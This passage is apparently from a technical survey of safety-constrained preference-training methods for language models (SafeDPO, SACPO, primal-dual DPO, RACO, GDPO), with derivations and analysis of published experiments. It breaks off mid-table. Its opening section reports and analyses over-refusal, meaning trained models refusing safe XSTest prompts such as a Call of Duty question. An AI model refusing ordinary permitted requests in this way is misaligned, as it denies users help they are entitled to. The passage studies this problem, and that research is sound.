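A model can avoid harm by refusing too many requests. The XSTest benchmark tests for this problem with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, resemble dangerous requests. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge and counted both full and partial refusals.

| Training | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
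|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Safe RLHF gave 31 harmful answers and refused 8 safe requests, while SafeDPO gave no harmful answers and refused 31 safe requests. Which result is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is in a given application.

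Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the hard constraint. The ideal policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, so the trained model may become cautious about harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A limit on average cost allows a small probability of harm, which leaves more room to answer borderline requests.

The loss of cost magnitudes could have the same effect. A response barely over the boundary gets the same label as an extremely dangerous one, so SafeDPO pushes against both equally hard. This does little to make the model treat borderline topics more gently than dangerous ones. The XSTest results can't show whether the missing magnitudes or the hard constraint is responsible, because Safe RLHF differs from SafeDPO in both respects. Safe RLHF also trains on its own answers and lacks SafeDPO's margin, and either difference could contribute. A more informative experiment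 would keep SafeDPO's rule but make Δ proportional to the difference in cost between the two responses. If refusals of safe prompts fell while the share of harmless answers stayed near 100%, the missing magnitudes would be the likelier cause.

Some evidence points to a cause unrelated to either. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight base models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF data. DPO and SafeDPO both made the models much safer, but both also increased over-refusal and lowered the quality of ordinary answers, so over-refusal is not specific to SafeDPO's rule. When they examined one model, Gemma 2, more closely, they found that both methods also made the preferred responses less probable than before training. This can happen because the two losses depend only on the difference between the responses' log-probabilities. If the dispreferred response becomes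 less probable faster than the preferred one, the loss still falls, and the lost probability goes to other text, which may include refusals.

Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, Suan, adds a penalty that keeps the probability of each response close to its value under the reference policy. It refused fewer safe requests than DPO or SafeDPO and came close to DPO's level of safety. Suan's training data also lacks cost magnitudes, yet Suan avoids much of the over-refusal. Their absence is therefore unlikely to fully explain SafeDPO's 12.4%, though it may contribute.

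## SACPO and primal-dual DPO: training on one objective at a time

C-DPO, BFPO and SafeDPO combine helpfulness and safety in the dataset, before training starts. Stepwise alignment leaves both sets of labels unchanged and trains on them one after the other. DPO on the helpfulness labels produces a helpfulness model, and a second run on the safety labels turns that model into the final one. Because the helpfulness model was trained on only one objective, a developer who keeps both models can work out what the second run added.

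### Why two stages can replace one

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, introduced this approach as SACPO. The problem is the one behind Safe RLHF, with a limit on average cost. For a given λ, the best policy is π_ref · exp((r − λc)/β), divided by a constant for each prompt. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

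π_ref · exp((r − λc)/β) = π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(−λc/β)

The first two factors on the right are the best policy for helpfulness alone, again up to a constant for each prompt. Call that policy π_reward. The solution to the whole problem is then

π_final(y|x) = π_reward(y|x) · exp( −λ · c(x, y)/β ) / Y(x)

where Y(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as the solution from which DPO follows, with π_reward as the reference policy, −c as the reward and β/λ as the KL coefficient. Ordinary DPO on safety labels therefore completes the job. Write y_s for the safer response in a pair and y_h for the more harmful one:

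L = −log σ( (β/λ) · [ log( π(y_s|x)/π_reward(y_s|x) ) − log( π(y_h|x)/π_reward(y_h|x) ) ] )

A larger λ makes the coefficient smaller, which lets the policy move further from the helpfulness model to reduce harm. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, a developer could also train on safety first. The factorization depends on the KL penalty, and Wachi and colleagues note that it fails for other measures of divergence.

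Training in separate stages also loosens the data requirements. The two datasets need not share prompts, and each stage can use its own algorithm, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. Developers can test the model between stages, or skip the first stage by starting from an open model already trained to be helpful. Nguyen and colleagues consider the multi-stage pipeline a drawback of SACPO, but it also produces the intermediate model that developers can test.

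### The rearranged loss of primal-dual DPO

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reach the second stage by a route that resembles the derivation of MODPO. They start from the equation for the best policy,

r − λc = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x)

and solve it for the cost:

c = (1/λ) · [ r − β log(π/π_ref) − β log Z(x) ]

Annotators who compare two responses for harm reveal something about the difference in c. Z(x) cancels in that difference, but the unknown reward r remains. MODPO would estimate the missing score with a separate model. Du and colleagues use the helpfulness model instead, because its implicit reward β log(π_reward/π_ref) differs from r only by a constant for each prompt. The loss becomes

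L = −log σ( (β/λ) · ( G_reward − G ) )

G_reward is log(π_reward/π_ref) for y_h minus the same quantity for y_s, and G is the corresponding gap for the policy in training. The π_ref terms cancel in G_reward − G, leaving log(π_reward/π) for y_h minus log(π_reward/π) for y_s, so this loss is identical to SACPO's. The important difference between the methods is how they choose λ.

Du and colleagues stress that their method uses less memory. It trains two models, while Safe RLHF and C-DPO train a reward model, a cost model and a policy.

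### Choosing λ

SACPO has no rule for finding λ. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for β/λ and advise against updating λ during training, because each update needs another round of optimization and a noisy measurement of the policy's safety. Their practical variant, P-SACPO, runs the second stage once with a deliberately large λ. It then averages the parameters of the resulting model and the helpfulness model, in proportions q and 1 − q. Changing q adjusts the trade-off between helpfulness and safety without further training.

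Primal-dual DPO adjusts λ in a loop, after training the helpfulness model once:

1. The rearranged loss trains a policy at the current λ.
2. The policy answers a sample of prompts, and annotators judge repeatedly whether each answer is unsafe.
3. The algorithm converts the share of "unsafe" verdicts p into a cost, log(p/(1 − p)). A share of 50% means a cost of 0, and 73% means a cost of 1.
4. With a limit of 0, λ_new = λ + η · (average cost), where η is the step size. The algorithm keeps λ between 0 and a fixed maximum, then returns to step 1.

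The safe-or-unsafe verdicts provide a fixed zero point, which comparisons lack. Each answer needs many verdicts, because the formula gives an infinite cost if every annotator agrees. After the last round, the theoretical version of the algorithm selects one of its policies at random, so a useful archive would include the λ for each policy.

The experiments simplify this loop. One version fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The adaptive version starts from the model trained at λ = 2, runs for 20 more steps and replaces the annotators with a public cost model, so it does need a third network, though the developer doesn't have to train it. Over those steps, λ rose while the policy was over the limit and then fell.

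One-shot dualization finds λ before training the policy at all. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* states the limit as a required improvement in safety over the reference policy. Let h(x, y) be the amount by which a response's safety score exceeds that target. The best λ ≥ 0 minimizes

D(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp( (r + λh)/β ) ] ]

The inner average is over responses from the reference policy, so one batch of scored samples is enough to evaluate D at any λ. D is convex, and its slope at λ is the average of h under the optimal policy for that λ. At D's minimum, the policy therefore meets the target exactly, unless the policy at λ = 0 already exceeds it.

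Suppose the two responses in pair 1 are the only possible ones, the reference gives each 50%, and β is 0.5. Let A have a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and let B have a reward and cost of 0. The reference's average cost is then 0.5. To bring the average down to 0.3, the policy must give A a probability of 30%, or log-odds of −0.85. The best policy's log-odds are (2 − λ)/0.5, so λ must be 2.42.

The paper tested such predictions with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. It computed λ for each of eight safety targets and trained a model with each value. The measured safety gains were close to the predicted ones. One version of the method, MoCAN, uses reward and safety models and draws its new labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so a response with a larger lead in score wins more often.

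The other version, PECAN, trains one DPO model for helpfulness and one for safety, and uses their implicit rewards as scores. It then trains a third model on the combined scores. Its limit applies to improvement over the reference policy, so the unknown constant for each prompt cancels and the scores need no fixed zero. If PECAN's developers keep the two preliminary models, they have a separate record of each objective.

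A λ that is correct in theory may still be wrong for a real network. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that methods that compute λ without iterating do not reach the optimal policy among those a language model's parameters can express, and that methods that alternate between updating the policy and λ often fail to converge.

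### Recovering the cost lead from two checkpoints

Taking logarithms of SACPO's formula for π_final gives

λ · c(x, y) = β log( π_reward(y|x)/π_final(y|x) ) − β log Y(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. If both stages reached their optima, it follows that

λ · (A's lead in cost) = β · [ log(π_reward/π_final) for A − log(π_reward/π_final) for B ]

For the running example, take β = 0.5 and λ = 1.

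| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead in reward | +2 | 0 |
| A's lead in cost | +1 | −1 |
| Log-ratio gap to π_ref, helpfulness model | 2/0.5 = 4 | 0/0.5 = 0 |
| Log-ratio gap to π_ref, final model | (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2 | (0 + 1)/0.5 = 2 |
| Difference between the two gaps | 2 | −2 |
| Difference × β | +1 | −1 |

The final model must have the same gap in both pairs because a single merged policy identifies only the weighted sum of the two leads. The helpfulness model's gap differs between the pairs. In effect, the two checkpoints give two sums with known weights, λ = 0 for the helpfulness model and λ = 1 for the final model, which is enough to solve for both leads.

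This procedure uses no cost model, yet anyone with the two checkpoints can compute a cost lead for any two finished responses to the same prompt. What they can learn depends on which models the developer releases.

| Models available | What they give for a pair of responses |
|---|---|
| Final model alone | neither lead, nor their sum |
| Reference and final | the combined lead, r − λc |
| Reference and helpfulness | the lead in reward |
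| Helpfulness and final | the lead in cost |
| All three | both leads |

Readers also need β for the reward lead and the ratio β/λ for the cost lead. Without these values, readers could still rank responses and compare the relative sizes of leads. The fourth row is convenient for a developer who adds a safety stage to an existing open model, since the cost lead doesn't require the model that the open model started from.

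P-SACPO needs one extra step because no simple formula connects the averaged model's probabilities to λ. The averaging is linear in the parameters, so it can be undone. Subtracting (1 − q) times the helpfulness model's parameters from the merged model's parameters, then dividing by q, gives the second-stage model. At q = 0.25, the division multiplies any rounding errors by four. If the developer releases only the merged model, this step is impossible too.

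### What can go wrong with the recovery

A poor helpfulness model does little damage to the recovered costs. Du and colleagues prove that their second stage has the same solutions as fitting a cost model to the safety labels and then training the policy on it. In the proof, the fitted cost is β/λ times the log-ratio of the two checkpoints, regardless of what the first stage learned.

Suppose the helpfulness model overestimates A's reward lead in pair 1 as 3, so its gap is 6 instead of 4. The second stage then produces a gap of (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4. The two gaps still differ by 2, so the recovered cost lead is still 1, even though the reward lead read from the helpfulness model is wrong. As with MODPO's margin model, recovering the cost lead this way requires the original checkpoint. If a developer lost it and trained a better replacement with the correct gap of 4, the formula would return a cost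 lead of 0 instead of 1.

Errors in the second stage do not cancel. That stage starts from the helpfulness model, so the model being trained is identical to it at first and moves away during training. If training stops when the final model's gap in pair 1 has fallen only from 4 to 3, the recovered cost lead is 0.5. Stopping early therefore makes responses look more alike in harm than the labels imply.

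Small changes unrelated to harm can also add up over a long text. Suppose response A is 300 tokens longer than B, and the second stage lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The difference between the gaps changes by 3, which makes A's cost appear 1.5 higher relative to B's. Dividing by λ magnifies such errors when λ is small, so at λ = 0.1 the same drift would add 15.

The recovery also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If the same response always wins, DPO keeps increasing the recovered lead, so its size depends on how long training runs. Datasets often have only one label per pair, so a sensible lead has to come from the network generalizing across similar pairs whose labels disagree. The theoretical version of primal-dual DPO limits the problem by allowing only policies whose implied costs stay within a fixed range, but Du and colleagues leave out this restriction in their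 experiments.

For a response unlike anything in the safety data, the difference between the checkpoints may also reflect style or length, because no label has constrained it. SACPO makes this more likely by allowing different prompts in each stage, since the reward leads may be reliable on one set of prompts and the cost leads on another. The formula does not apply to unfinished responses, because their probabilities depend on every way the text could continue. A developer with both checkpoints could check the recovered cost leads on held-out pairs against human harm labels or a separate cost model.

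### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees cover the policy's performance and do not directly ensure accurate recovery, but they depend on many of the same conditions. Both papers assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly within the cost limit. A model that refuses anything doubtful usually does so.

Wachi and colleagues also assume that reward and safety are linear functions of shared features. Their bounds on lost performance and on violation of the limit grow exponentially with the uncertainty in the data and with the distance between the chosen λ and the best one. With β = 0.1 and score weights of size at most 1, an error of 0.1 in λ contributes a factor of e², or about 7, while an error of 0.5 contributes e^10, or about 22,000. Du and colleagues object that this makes the guarantee depend on knowing the best λ in advance.

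Their own bounds have no such term, since their loop searches for λ. The shortfall and the violation approach zero as the numbers of rounds, annotator verdicts and preference data increase, provided the data cover the relevant responses well. One part of the error falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If coverage is poor, the bounds can become arbitrarily large. A second algorithm adds exploration bonuses and gathers new preferences as it trains, so it does not depend on existing coverage.

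We can conclude little from these results about a model of realistic size. The analysis treats every combination of prompt and response as a separate item, so a response missing from the data counts as uncovered even if it differs from a covered one by a single comma. The bounds also increase with the number of possible texts, which is enormous. Du and colleagues leave extending the analysis to policies with a limited set of parameters for future work, because the problem may then no longer be convex. The guarantees also concern average cost, so they do not rule out the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described.

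### Experiments with SACPO

Wachi and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for safety. They used separate prompts because GPT-4 tended to rate safer models as more helpful when it judged both qualities on dangerous prompts.

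DPO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and so did KTO followed by DPO. The safety stage greatly improved harmlessness but slightly reduced helpfulness. Using KTO for the safety stage worked much worse, and Wachi and colleagues could not fully explain why.

In theory, the order of training does not change the exact optimum, and training on safety first usually gave comparable models. At β/λ = 0.01, however, the results differed noticeably, which suggests that at least one of the runs was far from the optimum. Recovered cost leads would also be least trustworthy in that situation.

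P-SACPO outperformed DPO soups. Its safety model started from the helpfulness model, whereas DPO soups trains the two models separately.

### Experiments with primal-dual DPO

Du and colleagues used the same starting model and PKU-SafeRLHF. In GPT-4's ratings, their model with λ fixed at 3 beat SACPO, SafeDPO and PECAN and roughly matched P-SACPO, while the adaptive version beat P-SACPO. Both versions lost to the third-round Safe RLHF model, which had used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. The fixed-λ version needed one GPU and the adaptive version four. Helpfulness and harmlessness ratings rose together, probably because the test questions were safety-sensitive and GPT-4 again gave safer models credit for helpfulness.

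The adaptive version looks weaker on the numerical scores, which come from an early pair of public reward and cost models. Higher is better in both columns.

| Version | Harmlessness (−cost) | Helpfulness (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 3, all helpfulness labels | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| λ = 3, 10% of helpfulness labels | 11.51 | −0.02 |
| λ = 3, 5% of helpfulness labels | 11.76 | −0.40 |
| λ = 3, 1% of helpfulness labels | 12.12 | −0.69 |
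| Adaptive λ, cost limit 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| Adaptive λ, cost limit 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| Adaptive λ, cost limit 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adaptive λ, cost limit 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Du and colleagues chose a limit of 1.495 for the adaptive version. By these scores, that model is both less safe and less helpful than the one with λ fixed at 3, the opposite of GPT-4's ranking. A different cost model guided the λ updates, which may explain part of the disagreement. The scores are also very sensitive to the limit. Raising it by 0.005, to 1.5, improves helpfulness by almost 6 points. These results make it hard to conclude that the adaptive rule reliably improves the model.

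In the first four rows, the final scores depend little on the helpfulness stage. Cutting that stage's data from about 27,000 pairs to about 270 lowered the final reward by only 0.83 and made the model safer. A helpfulness model trained on so few labels would be a poor record of reward, but this is hard to see from the final model's scores.

Du and colleagues also tested the method on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat false beliefs they picked up from people. They describe the method's trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness across the two datasets as state of the art, but on PKU-SafeRLHF the Safe RLHF model is an exception.

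### Does SafeDPO learn cost inefficiently?

Du and colleagues say that SafeDPO trains only one model but learns cost information inefficiently, which limits its performance. They cite SafeDPO's lower rating in the GPT-4 comparison as evidence. However, to give all methods the same starting point, they ran the published SafeDPO code directly on Alpaca-7B and skipped the supervised fine-tuning on preference data that normally comes first. The comparison therefore does not test SafeDPO as its developers designed it.

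Kim and colleagues report much stronger results for SafeDPO with that step included. GPT-4 judged 100% of its answers harmless on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, and it had the highest average harmlessness score in a comparison that included SACPO and P-SACPO. On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers but refused 12.4% of the safe prompts. SACPO gave harmless answers to 86% of the unsafe prompts and refused 2.4% of the safe ones, while the figures for P-SACPO were 84.5% and 1.2%. This comparison has the reverse problem, because SafeDPO started from the fine-tuned model, while the released SACPO models had started from Alpaca-7B without that step.

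If learning the cost efficiently means avoiding unsafe answers, SafeDPO's results contradict the criticism, though Kim and colleagues concede that swapping labels may suppress unsafe answers only gradually, which is why they added the margin Δ. The criticism is stronger if it refers to the amount of harm, because SafeDPO learns whether each response is safe, while the second stage of SACPO or primal-dual DPO also learns from comparisons between two safe responses or two unsafe ones. Those comparisons allow the two checkpoints to yield a graded cost.

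## RACO and GDPO: separate losses or rewards without a critic

SACPO and primal-dual DPO keep helpfulness and safety apart by training on them at different times. RACO and GDPO train on all objectives at once but combine them late in each training step, RACO by adding gradients and GDPO by adding normalized scores. Neither method has a critic, so they help separate the question of whether a method has a critic from the question of when it sums the objectives, which are easy to confuse.

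| Training method | Critics | What it adds together |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on a weighted sum of rewards | one | scores of a finished response |
| Safe RLHF | two | reward and cost losses, computed from separate advantages for every token |
| GRPO on a weighted sum of rewards | none | scores of a finished response |
| GDPO | none | normalized scores of a finished response |
| DPO loss weighting | none | preference losses, with fixed weights |
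| RACO | none | gradients of the preference losses, with weights that change at every step |

RACO combines the objectives as late as possible without using a critic, while PPO on a weighted sum combines them as early as possible even though it has one.

Summing later changes what the policy learns only if a nonlinear step transforms the separate quantities first. The gradient of a weighted sum of losses equals the weighted sum of their gradients, so computing two gradients and adding them with fixed weights gives exactly the same update as loss weighting, the simple baseline for MODPO. RACO and GDPO each apply a nonlinear step before the sum.

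### RACO's update rule

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RACO, which needs pairs of responses with one label per objective. For each objective i, RACO orders each pair by that objective's label and computes an ordinary DPO loss L_i. It uses no reward model, and the developer chooses weights w_i that add up to 1.

Loss weighting would follow the combined gradient g_w = w_1·g_1 + w_2·g_2. When the two gradients conflict, a step along g_w can lower one loss and raise the other, even if a different step would lower both. RACO therefore corrects g_w with a modified form of conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), an algorithm from multi-task learning. Each training step has four parts:

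1. Compute the gradient g_i of each loss on a batch of pairs, and their weighted sum g_w.
2. Find correction weights p_i, none negative and adding up to 1, that minimize g_p · g_w + c·|g_w|·|g_p|, where g_p is the sum of p_i·g_i.
3. Clip each correction weight to the developer's weight, q_i = min(p_i, w_i), and let g_q be the sum of q_i·g_i.
4. Update the parameters: θ_new = θ − η · ( g_w + c·|g_w| · g_q/|g_q| ).

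The vertical bars mean the length of a vector, and η is the step size. The constant c, between 0 and 1, limits the correction to c times the length of g_w. Part 2 indirectly finds the direction, within this distance of g_w, that makes the smallest improvement among the losses as large as possible. For two objectives, this means solving a quadratic equation.

RACO adds part 3, the clipping, to CAGrad. Because CAGrad protects the loss that is doing worst, it can put most of the correction on an objective to which the developer gave little weight. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts on which the objectives disagree completely and have weights of 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad gives the first objective a correction weight of 0.69 and the second 0.31, and the correction points partly against g_w (the cosine between them is −0.46). Clipping reduces the 0.69 to 0.05, which raises the cosine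 to 0.98.

The full update is still a weighted sum of g_1 and g_2, so we can calculate its effective weights. The published numbers imply that c is about 0.9. With that value, and with the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the 5% objective has an effective weight of about 31% with CAGrad and 10% with clipping. So even in RACO, the recorded weights can be off by a factor of two at a given step. Logging the effective weights would serve the same purpose as logging λ in Safe RLHF, and RACO computes everything needed to do it.

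### Where RACO's training leads

Let L_w be the weighted sum of the losses. The convergence theorem assumes that the gradient of each loss changes at a bounded rate, and it requires a step size of at most 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the corresponding bound for L_w. Any limit point of training is then a critical point of L_w, meaning that its gradient is zero there. It is also Pareto-critical, which means that no direction of change lowers every loss at once to a first approximation. After T steps,

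smallest |g_w|² so far ≤ 2 · L_w(start) / ( η · (1 − c²) · T )

The correction is always shorter than g_w, so a small enough step still lowers L_w, and the correction shrinks as g_w does. Where the gradient of the weighted sum is zero, no direction can lower every loss, because it would also lower the sum. A larger c loosens the bound, which is 1.2 times as large at c = 0.4 as at c = 0, and 2.8 times as large at c = 0.8.

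The theorem matters for provenance because it shows that RACO ends at a critical point of the same loss that ordinary loss weighting minimizes. If the policy could represent any probabilities, the ideal result would be the same for both methods. In the running example, at equal weights, it would have the log-ratio gaps calculated earlier for loss weighting, 0.60 for pair 1 and 0.94 for pair 2. Keeping the gradients separate changes the path that training takes. In a real network, which has many critical points, it may also change the final policy, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a clearer trace of each objective in that policy.

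Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the proof has limits. It treats gradients as exact, although the algorithm estimates them from small batches. A Pareto-critical policy also may not be Pareto-optimal, because a larger change might still improve every objective.

A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, clipping never weakens the guaranteed drop in L_w at each step relative to unclipped CAGrad, and usually strengthens it. The theorem does not compare clipping with plain gradient descent. In the two-prompt example, L_w after 100 steps was 0.27 for CAGrad, 0.22 with clipping and 0.20 for plain descent on the weighted loss, which had essentially reached the minimum. The case for RACO over loss weighting therefore depends on experiments with language models.

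### Pairs on which the objectives disagree

RACO's correction matters most when the labels often conflict. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that helpfulness and harmlessness favour different responses in 53.83% of BeaverTails pairs. In HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, at least two of three objectives disagree on 12% of pairs, and at least two of five disagree on 18%.

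To measure the effect, they trained Alpaca-7B with MODPO and with DPO soups on equal-sized training sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicting. As the share of conflicts rose, the fronts fell for both methods and both datasets. The decline was larger for helpfulness and harmlessness than for HelpSteer's correctness and verbosity. At 90%, the models trained with DPO soups were barely better than the model before alignment. A Llama 2 model trained with DPO soups on BeaverTails showed the same pattern.

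The sum of the two DPO losses on a conflicting pair has its minimum at a log-ratio gap of 0, so the pair pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's odds. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain the problem by saying that the two losses are negatives of each other. This is not quite right, because their sum would then be constant and conflicting pairs would have no effect at equal weights. DPO soups probably have a similar pull back towards the reference policy. When 90% of the labels are opposite, the two single-objective models move in nearly opposite directions, and averaging their parameters brings the result back close to the start.

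Removing conflicts also made the models trained at different weights more alike, so a developer had less control over the trade-off. This happens because only pairs with different labels distinguish helpfulness from safety. If both objectives favour the same response in every pair, the two losses are identical and the weights make no difference.

The proposed remedy, SIPO, has models trained on each objective write and revise new responses to a prompt. It keeps a new response only if its implicit rewards are higher than those of both original responses on every objective, then trains the models to prefer it to each original. On BeaverTails this raised the average helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0. The new pairs have the same label for every objective, so they improve the policy without adding information that distinguishes the objectives.

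### How well RACO works

Chen and colleagues first tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. One objective was quality, as judged by people, and the other was brevity, for which the shorter summary was always preferred. The two objectives conflicted on 60% of the pairs. The researchers compared RACO with loss weighting and AMoPO, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

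At unequal weights, the baselines generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the outermost front on both models. The measure was the average of σ( log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) ) over 2,000 held-out pairs, computed once with the quality labels and once with the brevity labels. On a conflicting pair, the two values add up to 1, so a gain on one objective is an equal loss on the other. The sum of the two averages can therefore rise only through pairs on which the objectives agree. RACO's joint improvement means that it learned more from those pairs, or lost less on them, not that it resolved the disagreement in the others.

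RACO also did better, especially at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, when judge models scored newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness to the post.

The training pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness came from BeaverTails. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the two baselines for four models, giving eight comparisons at each weight. It judged both qualities but gave priority to harmlessness.

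| Weight on helpfulness | Lowest win rate for RACO | Highest win rate for RACO | Comparisons below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 53% | 77% | 0 of 8 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 71% | 3 of 8 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 79% | at least 3 of 8 |

RACO's advantage is clearest when helpfulness has most of the weight, where a method that simply follows the weights would sacrifice the most safety. At high weights on harmlessness, RACO was slightly less harmless than the baselines in some settings but much more helpful, which this judge rewards less. The win rates are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests 83 prompts with ties counted as half a win. If so, two equally good models could easily produce win rates anywhere from 40% to 60%, and about two thirds of the results fall in that range.

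Chen and colleagues did not compare RACO with MODPO because they considered AMoPO the strongest method of that type. They tuned c separately for different groups of models, choosing 0.4 for some and 0.8 for others. Clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It made little difference at equal weights, where the correction weights exceeded the developer's weights less often.

After RACO training, a developer has separate labels and, if the training program saved them, separate gradients or effective weights for each step. RACO uses no scoring models, and it produces no checkpoint trained on only one objective, so the developer cannot use SACPO's method to recover the cost lead.

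### Summing before or after normalizing

GRPO and GDPO are online reinforcement-learning methods, not variants of DPO. During training, the policy generates new groups of responses, a reward model or a fixed rule scores them, and comparing scores within each group replaces the critic.

When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and apply GRPO to the total:

GRPO advantage = ( total − group mean of the totals ) / group standard deviation of the totals

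Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), at NVIDIA, reverse the order in *GDPO*. They normalize each reward k within the group and then add the results:

GDPO advantage = sum over k of w_k · ( r_k − group mean of r_k ) / group standard deviation of r_k

A last step subtracts the training batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation of the batch's advantages, so that updates don't grow as developers add rewards.

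The division accounts for the whole difference, because subtracting each reward's mean and then adding gives the same result as adding and then subtracting the mean of the totals. Dividing by separate standard deviations changes the weight on reward k from w_k to w_k divided by that reward's standard deviation in the group, so GDPO applies a different trade-off to every prompt. A developer would need the individual reward scores of all the responses in the group to reconstruct that trade-off, plus the batch statistics for the exact scale.

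The simplest example in *GDPO* has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The table gives the first response's score before the second's. The last column leaves out the batch step.

| Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Total | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −1.4142, +1.4142 |
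| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For totals of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are ±0.5/0.7071 = ±0.7071. Doubling the difference between the totals also doubles the standard deviation, so GRPO gives the same advantages in the first three rows. GDPO gives a larger advantage to a response that wins on both rewards, but it still doesn't distinguish the first row from the third. In the last row, each response wins on one reward, and GDPO treats this disagreement the same as a tie.

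GDPO also distinguishes the two pairs in the running example. Suppose A and B are the only responses in the group and the rewards are r and −c. A's total reward is 1 higher than B's in both pairs, so GRPO gives A an advantage of +0.71 each time. With GDPO, A gets +0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for safety in pair 1, which add up to 0. In pair 2, the helpfulness scores are equal and contribute nothing, so A gets only the +0.71 for safety.

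With two responses, normalizing each reward separately keeps only the direction of each difference and discards its size, so A's 2-point lead in helpfulness in pair 1 counts the same as its 1-point disadvantage in safety. This also makes near-ties sensitive to noise. If a noisy reward model gave A a helpfulness lead of 0.01 in pair 2, A's advantage would double to 1.41, and if it gave B that lead instead, A's advantage would drop to 0. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of differences within the group, but normalization still stretches a reward that hardly varies to the same scale as one that varies a lot. On a harmless prompt where every answer is safe, trivial differences in safety cost can influence the update as much as serious ones do on a dangerous prompt.

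Subtracting the group mean also removes the fixed zero that a Safe RLHF cost model provides. If every response in a group is unsafe, the less harmful ones still get a positive safety advantage. Both GRPO and GDPO have this limitation unless the developer adds a separate constraint.

### Why summing first merges so many cases

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), at Apple, prove in *BalCapRL* that GRPO also loses information when rewards take values other than 0 and 1. If the scores of all but one response in a group of at least three are fixed, the group's mean and standard deviation depend on the remaining response only through its weighted total, s. Its advantage is therefore some function f(s), so any two sets of scores with the same total get the same advantage. With equal weights, for example, (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) are indistinguishable.

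If each reward is normalized separately, the advantage is instead the sum of w_k · f_k(r_k) over the rewards. Moving 0.4 points from one reward to the other generally changes the advantage, because f_1 and f_2 depend on how the other responses scored on each reward.

The proof shows that GDPO doesn't merge the same cases as GRPO, but GDPO must still merge some. Its advantage, like GRPO's, is a single number that varies continuously with several scores, so many combinations of scores must produce the same value. With two rewards, these combinations lie on straight lines in GRPO, while in GDPO they generally lie on curves whose position depends on the rest of the group. Neither advantage is enough to recover the separate scores without further records.

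### Cases that still cancel

Liu, Dong and colleagues give a three-response example to show the benefit of normalizing first. Reward 1 is (1, 1, 0) and reward 2 is (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO produces no update. According to the paper, GDPO would yield non-zero advantages. That is true of the two rewards separately, but not of their sum at equal weights:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
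|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized reward 1 | +0.577 | +0.577 | −1.155 |
| Normalized reward 2 | −0.577 | −0.577 | +1.155 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same happens in a group of any size if there are two such rewards and every response earns exactly one of them. Reward 2 is then 1 minus reward 1, so the two rewards have opposite deviations from the mean and the same standard deviation. Unequal weights would prevent the cancellation, but the weighted totals would then differ too, so GRPO would also produce an update.

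Three rewards can give the result the example was meant to show. With four responses, let the rewards be (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Every total is again 1, so GRPO gives zero. The normalized values are:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
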